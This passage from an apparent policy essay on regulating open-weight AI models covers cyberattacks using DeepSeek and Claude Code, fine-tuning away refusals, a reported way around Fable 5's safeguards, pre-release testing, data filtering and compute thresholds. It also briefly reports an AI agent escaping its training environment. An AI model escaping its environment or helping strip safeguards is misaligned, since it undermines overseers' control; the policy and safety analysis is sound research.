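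Others drew broader conclusions from this. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, wrote that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks Chinese ones handle. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that attackers ignore guardrails and that open source is the fastest way to give every defender the same abilities. Forlini quotes both men in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026) and notes that Delangue has built his business on open models. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own disclosure. It advised others to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, and added that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

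The incident supports the letter in two ways. First, an open model did a job that the closed ones wouldn't do. Second, the attack came from OpenAI's own models, so keeping their weights private did not prevent it.

But developers can also deal with refusals without publishing weights. OpenAI and Anthropic already let organisations register to use the models with the strongest security skills. Registration could get an investigator past the filters, although the data would still go to the provider. A developer could also give its weights to a few security firms under contract. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access in controlled environments and holding the weights back from everyone else for two weeks.

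Hardware also limits how far open release can equip "everyone," as Delangue hopes. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, and Z.ai made it by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 without changing the architecture, so a defender needs powerful hardware to run either model. Hugging Face had that hardware, but a small water company would probably have to use a hosting provider.

### Recorded misuse of open models

Attackers have been using open models too. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports August 2026 findings by TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine work and to develop malicious software. TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs showing that the groups used DeepSeek's models throughout these operations, from scouting targets to writing code to exploit weaknesses.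 Its chief analyst, Charles Li, said hackers in China preferred DeepSeek because it was fairly powerful and had weak guardrails, while those of Western models took much more effort to bypass.

A smaller case shows the limits of such tools. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, was able to study one attacker closely because his AI agent accidentally exposed his working files to the internet. The attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek. According to Ampcus Cyber's *Chinese-Speaking Actor Uses DeepSeek and Hermes Agent for Autonomous Cyberattacks*, security settings on the target systems stopped every fully automated attack, but he manually stole data from three organisations and ran commands on systems at eleven more.

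Neither case proves that anyone had downloaded a model. DeepSeek also offers its models as a service, and whoever attacked the South Korean banks probably went through a reseller. The two cases show only that cheap, loosely guarded models help attackers. Cost seems to matter a great deal. TeamT5's researchers had not yet seen an attack that used Kimi K3, which they believed was too expensive for hackers to run.

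Attackers also misuse closed models, whose guardrails often raise the effort an attack takes only a little. TeamT5 found a group that got Anthropic's Claude Code to move through the systems of a Taiwanese technology company. In September 2025, Chinese state-backed hackers used the same tool against 30 organisations, including banks and government agencies. Lawfare describes an unskilled attacker who met very little resistance from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and judges that he could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on a user's own machine.

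With open models, other people will even remove the guardrails for the user. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the site held more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to break into systems, and in October it took down one that its maker had marketed for attacks, but others with similar descriptions stayed up. George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, which had signed the letter on the first day, said in November that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails".

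The letter assumes that comparable models will give defenders comparable results. The Center for AI Safety disputes this for cybersecurity, at least for now. An attacker can search thousands of systems for the same weakness at once and needs to find only a few that are open, while defenders have to repair every device. Even with the best model, a water company would still have to send someone to replace its old equipment. In July, attackers hit more than 100 American water facilities, about 30 of them in Minnesota. Such facilities used to be poor targets because each one takes effort to break into and serves few people, but automation makes it worthwhile to attack them all. It isn't publicly known which models, if any, the attackers used.

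Open models trail the best closed models on some cybersecurity tests but not others. In July, American and British government evaluators gave Kimi K3 41 tasks that involve attacking hardened software, and it never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. GLM-5.3, released in August, scored 54% on the same benchmark in Z.ai's own tests, compared with 32% for Kimi K3, 24% for GLM-5.2, and above 76% for the leading closed models. On another benchmark, which involves finding and confirming flaws instead of exploiting them, GLM-5.3 narrowly beat every closed model. That skill helps defenders if they can repair the flaws in time.

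### The marginal-risk test

Researchers had proposed a way to settle such disputes two years earlier. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that critics of open models often counted harms that people could already cause without them. What matters for policy, they wrote, is the marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model adds to what is possible with closed models or older tools such as a search engine. They set out six steps for assessing it:

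1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Establish how much of that harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence of harm that open models add.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

They checked earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that most had skipped some. They judged that open models at the time added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws but considerable risk in the production of fake sexual images of real people.

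That July the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used the same idea in a report to President Biden. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to gather evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to act if those signs appeared.

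The evidence has improved a great deal since then. AISI has measured the gap between open and closed models, and *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also put that model about four months behind closed ones in cyber skills. The 2024 judgement that open models add little to cyber risk was made when those models could do far less.

There has been less progress on readiness to act. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that in August the White House left open models out of the resulting voluntary scheme. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that the government might still review open models later if their abilities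 jump. Such a review would respond to capability, so officials would not have to wait for the demonstrated harm that the industry letter refers to.

The recorded attacks have mixed results on the marginal-risk test. Unit 42's attacker did better by hand, so the open model added little. The groups that TeamT5 followed doubled their attacks compared with a time when they used no AI, which doesn't show how much open weights added over closed models. Li's remark about the effort of bypassing Western guardrails suggests that the groups could have done less with closed models alone, but nobody has measured how much less.

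The test also works less well when new models appear every few months. Once GLM-5.2 is public, people judge GLM-5.3 against existing risk that includes GLM-5.2. Each release may add only a little risk beyond the one before, so all of them could pass even if together they made attacks far easier.

### Alexander's case for waiting

Alexander's argument does not depend on open models being safe. In his August essay on Astral Codex Ten, he calls himself neutral about them and predicts that they "probably won't be long-term sustainable". He sees their appeal, because an AI that people truly own might let them live as "free yeomen" instead of "corporate serfs". But he expects criminals to use open models for hacking until governments ban them. He advises people in AI safety to say so honestly and then do nothing about it.

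Alexander bases this advice on his view that the public hates to pay for protection against a threat that hasn't arrived and overreacts once it has. He cites September 11, COVID and the Hugging Face break-in. Campaigning for early action therefore takes a lot of effort, and he thinks people should do it only where the first warning would come too late. He counts a takeover by superintelligent AI as such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it could win in one strike. He worries less about a takeover that starts with open models, because closed ones would be about six months ahead. If the closed models are trustworthy, they can use that time to warn people and prepare defences.

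Hacking does not meet the condition. Criminals already hack hundreds of people a day, and Alexander expects the number to rise until the damage reaches billions of dollars, victims sue a few technology companies, and governments panic. He can't imagine governments standing by while the internet collapses. Since the supporters of open weights are strong and convinced they are right, he thinks a campaign for a ban today would use up the safety movement's political capital and still fail. He would still support good policies that happen to make open weights harder to publish, as long as their backers admit this side effect.

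Alexander finds bioterrorism scarier but applies the same reasoning. Most bioterrorists are bad at it. In Wikipedia's list of attacks by people outside government, the median death toll is zero. The agents they usually choose, such as anthrax and ricin, are hard to use on a large scale. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first sign might be an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one. He is confident that governments would respond by banning everything.

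The counterargument he considers strongest is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack, and so give warning, while AI's help is still modest. The chance of this depends heavily on the rates. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If AI's usefulness to attackers doubles every four months, that takes three years. If serious attempts occur at random, once every two years on average, the chance of none in that time is about 22%. If the usefulness instead doubles every month, the nine doublings take only nine months, and the chance of no attempt rises to 69%.

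Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. In the faster case, two attempts a year instead of one every two years would bring the chance of no warning back down to 22%. He adds that hacking alone should get people's attention. But nobody knows the real rates, and an attempt is a warning only if investigators learn that AI was involved. That is harder with a downloaded model, because no provider has a record of the requests. Even in the hacking cases, TeamT5's researchers couldn't always tell which model the attackers had used.

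Amodei raised a different problem in late July, in Anthropic's response to the industry letter. He agrees with the signatories that open models widen access and strengthen competition, but thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He worries most about biology, where he fears a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could cause a pandemic, using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID vaccines.

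Amodei's reply to the letter also counts against Alexander's argument. Anthrax and ricin don't spread from person to person, so an early attack with them might well kill only two people. A contagious virus can keep spreading after one successful release, so the first attack could be the catastrophe. Open models also trail closed ones by half a year, which is much more useful for repairing software than for preparing against a virus. Buterin's cleaner air and instant tests might stop a pandemic, but no country could introduce them everywhere in six months. Amodei admits that he doesn't know which side biology will favour and wants developers to find out by testing models before release.

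Alexander's confidence in the government's reaction is also doubtful. The White House exempted open models two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Later in August, a US government agency warned that hackers were using AI-generated code against critical infrastructure, and news emerged that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days. The Trump administration started a six-month pilot to look for security weaknesses at facilities in Texas.

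Alexander could answer that the damage was still too small, or that nobody had traced it to open weights. Investigators did trace the main model used in the South Korean bank attacks to DeepSeek, but parliament responded by summoning the heads of the banks. That fits his prediction that companies will first be blamed for poor security, but the ban he predicts has not yet followed. A ban would leave existing copies in place, and stopping new releases would require China's cooperation because Chinese laboratories publish most of the strongest open models.

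## The case for testing models first and withholding those that fail

The signatories of the industry letter accept that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. People who want governments to act earlier base their case on this point. Before publication, one organisation holds the weights, and one decision determines whether anyone else gets them. Afterwards, a government would have to deal separately with every business, host, hobbyist, criminal group and foreign army that has a copy. Supporters of pre-release testing therefore want developers to test each capable model first and keep the weights private if it proves too dangerous.

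### A decision nobody can reverse

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made this argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a few months after Meta released Llama 2. They accepted that open-sourcing had brought large net benefits to software and to most AI, and they doubted that any existing model posed extreme risks. But they expected that some later models would, and they pointed out that a release can't be undone. A developer who finds a flaw in a published model can issue a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and a person exploiting the flaw has good reason to keep the old one.

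Wrongly withholding a model is also easier to correct than wrongly publishing one, because a developer can release a harmless model a few months later but can't take back a dangerous one. Seger and colleagues therefore recommended keeping some models private "at least initially", until society had better defences. In the meantime, the developer could release the model in stages, or give researchers and auditors controlled access that preserves some of the benefits of openness.

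Delay also has a downside for defenders. Hugging Face needed an open model on the weekend of its break-in, and one released six months later would have come too late. And withholding a model protects people only until another developer publishes one as good. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that closed weights "may buy time" without changing the long-term outcome. Seger and her co-authors could accept most of that, since they were asking for time.

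### Amodei's three measures

Dario Amodei gave the best-known current version of the argument in the statement that Anthropic published on July 27, 2026. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or to repress its own people. Open weights hardly matter there, because the most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trains in secret for the Chinese army. His second worry is that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Here he thinks open weights can add to the risk. He supports three measures:

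- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. Amodei argues that China can't make enough chips to overtake American models without American ones. This measure is aimed at his first worry, but it would also slow the training of models that American law can't reach.
- Governments should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets a laboratory build a better model than its own chips would normally allow. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, though not past them.
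- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to go through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

Only the third measure directly affects whether a developer may publish. Amodei wants testing, rather than legislators' assumptions, to determine whether open models add risk and whether developers can reduce it.

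He wrote the statement partly to deny that Anthropic wanted a ban on Chinese open models. PPC Land, drawing on an Axios report of July 20, lists several restrictions that the Trump administration had considered. One was an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also drafted rules based on its powers over supply chains. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all of these restrictions. One of Axios's sources said that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories or their allies proposed to the administration a ban on open models.

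Amodei objects that a ban on use by American businesses would miss the people he worries about, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Law-abiding American companies and American hosts, two of the five kinds of holder, would obey it. A private person could easily ignore it, and a criminal group or a foreign state would continue using the models. The ban would also have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in.

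A ban makes more sense as a response to the House Homeland Security Committee's worry about a second Huawei. Stopping businesses from using Chinese models would reduce American dependence on them, even if criminals ignored the ban.

Amodei also says that testing would have to be global to work, "which means even the CCP would need to be on board". If nine laboratories withhold a dangerous model and a tenth publishes one, an attacker can use the tenth laboratory's model. Amodei thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because it has as much to fear from a pandemic as anyone. But he doesn't say in his statement who would run the tests in China or how other governments would check the results. Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights suggests that at least one Chinese laboratory will hold back a release for safety reasons, if only briefly and under conditions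 it sets itself.

### How a release threshold works

A release threshold is a level of ability, chosen in advance, above which a developer may not publish a model's weights. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, sets such levels. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards making known biological threats.

Testers can't wait to see whether novices make a weapon with a model's help, so they set tasks that stand in for difficult steps, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure or breaking into a simulated network. They then compare the model's scores with those of human experts. A high score doesn't prove that a novice would succeed, but a model that fails most of the tasks probably can't help much.

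Testers of a closed model can count the developer's filters and monitoring as part of the product. If the model is open, they have to assume that someone will remove its refusals and may also train it further. The tests must therefore measure how dangerous the model could become if someone with a realistic budget modified it.

Some margin is necessary even then, because people who obtain the weights keep them. In two years they will have better tools, more data and cheaper computing, whereas testers can try only the methods that exist today. A cautious regulator would set the threshold below the level expected to cause serious harm. How far below is a matter of judgement, and developers and regulators are likely to disagree.

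They may also disagree about who should do the testing. Developers know their models best but want to release them. Mishcon de Reya argues that AI laboratories shouldn't set the thresholds alone, and notes that a rich company can absorb the cost of compulsory testing more easily than a small open-source team. A public body such as AISI could do the work for small developers, though this would mostly shift the cost to taxpayers.

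A developer whose model fails the tests has several choices besides abandoning it. The developer can keep the weights and sell access to the model, give the weights to a few vetted organisations, or delay release until defences have improved. It can also train another version with less knowledge.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the tests OpenAI ran before releasing its pair of open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. They imagined an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They then played this attacker by applying OpenAI's own training methods to the larger model.

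They first rewarded the model for complying with requests it had learned to refuse. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained two specialised versions, one on biology tasks with a web browser and the other on 264 security puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions.

The further training raised biology scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below the High level. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1. The altered model fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory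 procedures.

The cyber version barely improved. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave hints. The model mostly failed for reasons that had little to do with security: it mismanaged its time, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches. An attacker can try again, so the researchers also estimated that 367 attempts would bring the model's success rate on professional-level puzzles to 75%. Someone probing a private copy of a program might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would attract attention.

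Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added little to the risk from existing open models, and OpenAI released the model. The company had chosen the tests and the comparison and stood to gain from the release. The researchers also didn't train the rival models for misuse, but this weakness in the comparison supports OpenAI's case, because those models' worst-case scores were probably higher than reported and gpt-oss would have added even less risk.

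The cyber result is outdated because it depended on gpt-oss being poor at long tasks in general, and open models have since become much better at them. A developer that repeated the exercise on GLM-5.3 would start with a far more capable model.

The researchers also recognised that a series of releases could each pass the marginal-risk test and still add up to a serious danger, so they advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. A fixed threshold accounts for absolute risk, but it ignores what other developers have already released. Once any developer has published a model above the threshold, keeping a similar one private protects hardly anyone.

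### Training models that know less

A developer might get a model to pass the test by keeping dangerous knowledge out of it. Removing the knowledge after training has not worked well, because a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer usually restore it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the model from learning it in the first place.

The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on topics related to biological threats. They then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of those terms. The stricter of two filters removed every document the search found, about 8% of the main training set. The other used a small AI classifier to check the flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training, and restored those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing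 power as training.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), filtering the data for some models but not others. The filtered models did as well as the others on general knowledge and common sense, but no better than chance on one set of questions about biological threats.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times longer than models with the best safeguards added after training.

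This is a large improvement from a low starting point. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of a few dollars an hour per chip. OpenAI's imagined attacker had at least ten thousand times as much to spend. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't many, and that anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more. They think good data would be harder to get than chips. The relatively harmless dataset they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to create, and few people could assemble a truly dangerous dataset.

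The filtered models were also about as good as the unfiltered ones at using a supplied passage that contained the answer. A model with web search could therefore recover some of the information filtered out of its training data, although a person who can find the right page can also read it without a model. A second technique, which disrupts the model's processing of such text, helped against this, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

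OpenAI had taken a milder approach with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous material and roughly halving several biology-related datasets. The model's biology scores were still in line with those of o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. The two results may be consistent if a model can learn a subject from half the usual data but not from almost none, though the models and tests differ too much to be sure.

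This kind of research is rare outside companies because it requires training models from scratch. Stella Biderman, who had the idea for the *Deep Ignorance* study, told Fortune (2025) that the big laboratories "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

Filtering also produces the same ignorant model for everyone, including vaccine researchers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, looked for a way to train once and then include or remove each subject. This is the joint work by Anthropic and the research company AE Studio that Amodei cites as promising for open models. Their method, called GRAM, works as follows:

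1. The developer adds a small module to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject. A layer's output is the output of its main part plus the outputs of any modules that are switched on.
2. Ordinary text trains the main part of the network.
3. Text about virology, for example, always trains the virology module but changes the main part only some of the time, so knowledge of the subject collects in the module.
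4. To make a version that lacks the subject, the developer deletes its module.

A single training run with four modules yields 2^4 = 16 versions, because each module can be present or absent. A developer could publish weights without the virology module and give the complete model only to trusted laboratories.

The most realistic experiment used models with 800 million weights and separated out virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as leaving the text out of training altogether, with little effect on anything else. GRAM did better than filtering when half the training text lacked subject labels, as much of it might in practice. The researchers scored each model by how far through normal training an ordinary model would be when it predicted the restricted text equally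 well. Filtered models scored 0.85 and GRAM models 0.60, where lower means more ignorant. (Even 0.60 is less worrying than it sounds, because a small model that knows only general English can already predict much of a virology paper.)

GRAM continued to match filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights, and larger models were harder to retrain on the missing subject. But GLM-5.3 is about 150 times larger than the biggest of these models. The researchers tried to restore the knowledge with about half a million tokens, about 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. They also measured only how well the models predicted text and did not test what anyone could do with them. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

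Both techniques look better suited to biology than to hacking. Much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific facts found in a fairly small number of documents. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skills, which no developer would remove from a model it wanted people to use. Roland and colleagues accept that a dangerous ability may be impossible to separate cleanly from useful ones when they overlap heavily.

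### Which models should have to take the test

Tests as thorough as OpenAI's would cost too much to run on every model uploaded to Hugging Face. Legislators need a cheap way to choose which models to test, and they have usually based the choice on how much computing power or money went into training.

California's SB 1047 combined the cost thresholds that Buterin criticised with a compute threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting among other things that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong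 in this category, and the European Commission can add smaller models to it.

Under the Act, developers who publish their weights under a free licence are exempt from several documentation duties, unless the model counts as a systemic risk. PPC Land notes that the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for counting as a general-purpose model. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the original training compute, and fine-tuning away a model's refusals takes far less than that.

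A compute threshold has real practical advantages. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and two engineers will get roughly the same answer. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use. DeepSeek's V3, Buterin's example of a strong model trained cheaply, used 37 billion of its weights at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

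This is only a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the one in SB 1047.

That gap tends to grow as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. A model that takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train today would be well above the European threshold, but in two years a developer could train an equally capable and equally dangerous model with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below it. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover a growing number of harmless models.

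Distillation weakens the link further, because the original model's developer has already paid for much of the learning. Anthropic has accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using 25,000 fake accounts to hold 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026). If so, the accounts averaged fewer than 1,200 exchanges each, a number that a busy programmer might also reach. Anthropic concedes that it can often identify such accounts only after much of the copying has happened.

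A capability threshold avoids these problems because it depends on the abilities people fear. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also thinks a threshold is easier to justify legally than a rule against openness, since regulators generally care about foreseeable harm rather than how a company licenses its product. But the tests require a finished model and skilled testers, and a developer that wants to pass can try less hard to bring out the model's most dangerous abilities.

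The two kinds of threshold work best together. Developers would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and could publish its weights only if it passed. Amodei's plan needs a similar first filter, since it exempts less capable models and somebody has to identify those before testing. Small models with unusual training, such as one distilled from a leading model or built specifically for virology, should be tested even if they fall below the compute threshold.

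### What governments can do now

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale or distribution, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act's duties also apply to foreign developers who offer models in the EU, but the Act doesn't set a test score above which a developer must keep its weights private.

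American law mainly requires disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state, but their models don't have to pass any test. New York's RAISE Act, which late amendments made similar to California's law, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

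The federal commitments are voluntary. Under the White House accord of September 29, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported. The six include Meta and Nvidia, which have published open models. No Chinese laboratory is among them. The separate White House scheme for testing models before release does not cover open models.

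The US government has nevertheless shown that it can stop a model. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a government letter that led it to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. It understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The examples Anthropic saw involved minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards before the launch.

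Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a broader reason. He feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The department relied on a 2018 export control law. A June 18 letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), a California Democrat, called this "a significant new application" of that power.

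After two weeks the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30 it withdrew the controls altogether, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, says Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively.

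Anthropic objected to how the government had used its power, but in the same statement it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". It also warned that recalling a model over one narrow way around its safeguards would, as a general standard, stop nearly all new releases. Every open model would fail that standard, because anyone can remove an open model's refusals. A workable threshold would have to be based on what the model can do once its refusals are removed.

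Officials could risk acting on thin evidence in June because they were able to undo the order 18 days later. With an open model, they would have had to decide before release, when the evidence is usually thinner. That is a good reason to settle the tests and the passing level in advance.

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That standard might work for a closed model that people were already using for an attack. It would be much harder to meet for unreleased weights, because the harm might come a year later from someone not yet known. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress.

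Even a much stronger American law would apply mainly to American developers, while Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish in China. Congress could go a little further by forbidding American sites such as Hugging Face to distribute untested models, and most businesses would then probably avoid those models. A determined person could still download them from a site in another country.

If the United States and China did agree on a common test, the test could cover all five kinds of holder for every later model, as long as nobody stole or leaked the weights. It would not affect existing copies of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, even if the next version of either model failed.

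## The case for an international slowdown

The common test that Dario Amodei wants would decide whether a developer may publish a finished model. Others want companies or governments to agree on a limit to how capable a model anyone may build. They worry mainly about AI that improves itself beyond human control, which could happen inside a company that never publishes any weights. Such a limit would also restrict open models, because developers couldn't publish models they weren't allowed to build.

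### Why AI companies ask for outside help

On July 28, 2026, the day after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, employees of the leading AI companies released a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Amodei also signed, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems.

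The signatories made a modest request for tools that could slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) describes them in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises them for seeking the groundwork for a slowdown without demanding one now. This let people with different views on when and how to slow down sign the letter. But the one-sentence request doesn't specify who would start a slowdown, what evidence would justify it, what would stop or for how long, and it doesn't mention open weights.

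The signatories turn to government because each company fears its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus that no laboratory can realistically slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. An AI company that slows down alone loses customers and staff, and a competitor builds the dangerous model anyway. In June, Altman and Pachocki had already called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when the world needs one, in *Built for broad benefit* (2026).

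In September, when an AI agent got out of the environment it was being trained in, OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models for a time without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It did so "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company can therefore stop by itself after a scare, but it is much more doubtful that it would stop for several years while competitors carried on. That same month, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon was leaving Anthropic because he thought neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

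### Data centres, Plan A and a treaty

The simplest proposal is the bill that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. It would halt the construction of new AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed protections for workers, consumers and the environment. Congress would start and end the moratorium by passing laws, without any test of AI's abilities. *AI’s Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) says that by July the push for a moratorium was becoming mainstream among Democrats.

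Existing data centres would keep running, and developers could build more capable models on the same chips as training methods improved. The moratorium would therefore slow American companies without capping how capable their models could become.

Plan A, which Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is more ambitious and more international. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the proposed deal as a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries continue to build more capable AI, but slowly and under inspection. Governments would start the slowdown because they judged the race too dangerous, without waiting for a model to reach a particular score.

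Plan A is meant to prevent both an AI takeover and a small group's monopoly on superintelligence. According to Buteau's summary, AI research would become transparent, and many more companies and countries could get close to the frontier. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo explains that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked what they were doing. The main pause would come once AI outperformed the best human experts. In the scenario, researchers use the extra years to turn alignment into a mature science before anyone builds superintelligence.

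The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, wants to stop much sooner. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition of states that bans large training runs and dangerous research. It has two main numerical limits:

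- Nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model, or more than 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing one. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Owners must register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and keep it where inspectors can monitor it.

The limits support each other. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at peak, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. Sixteen H100s would therefore need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a small hidden cluster wouldn't be much use for breaking the training limit.

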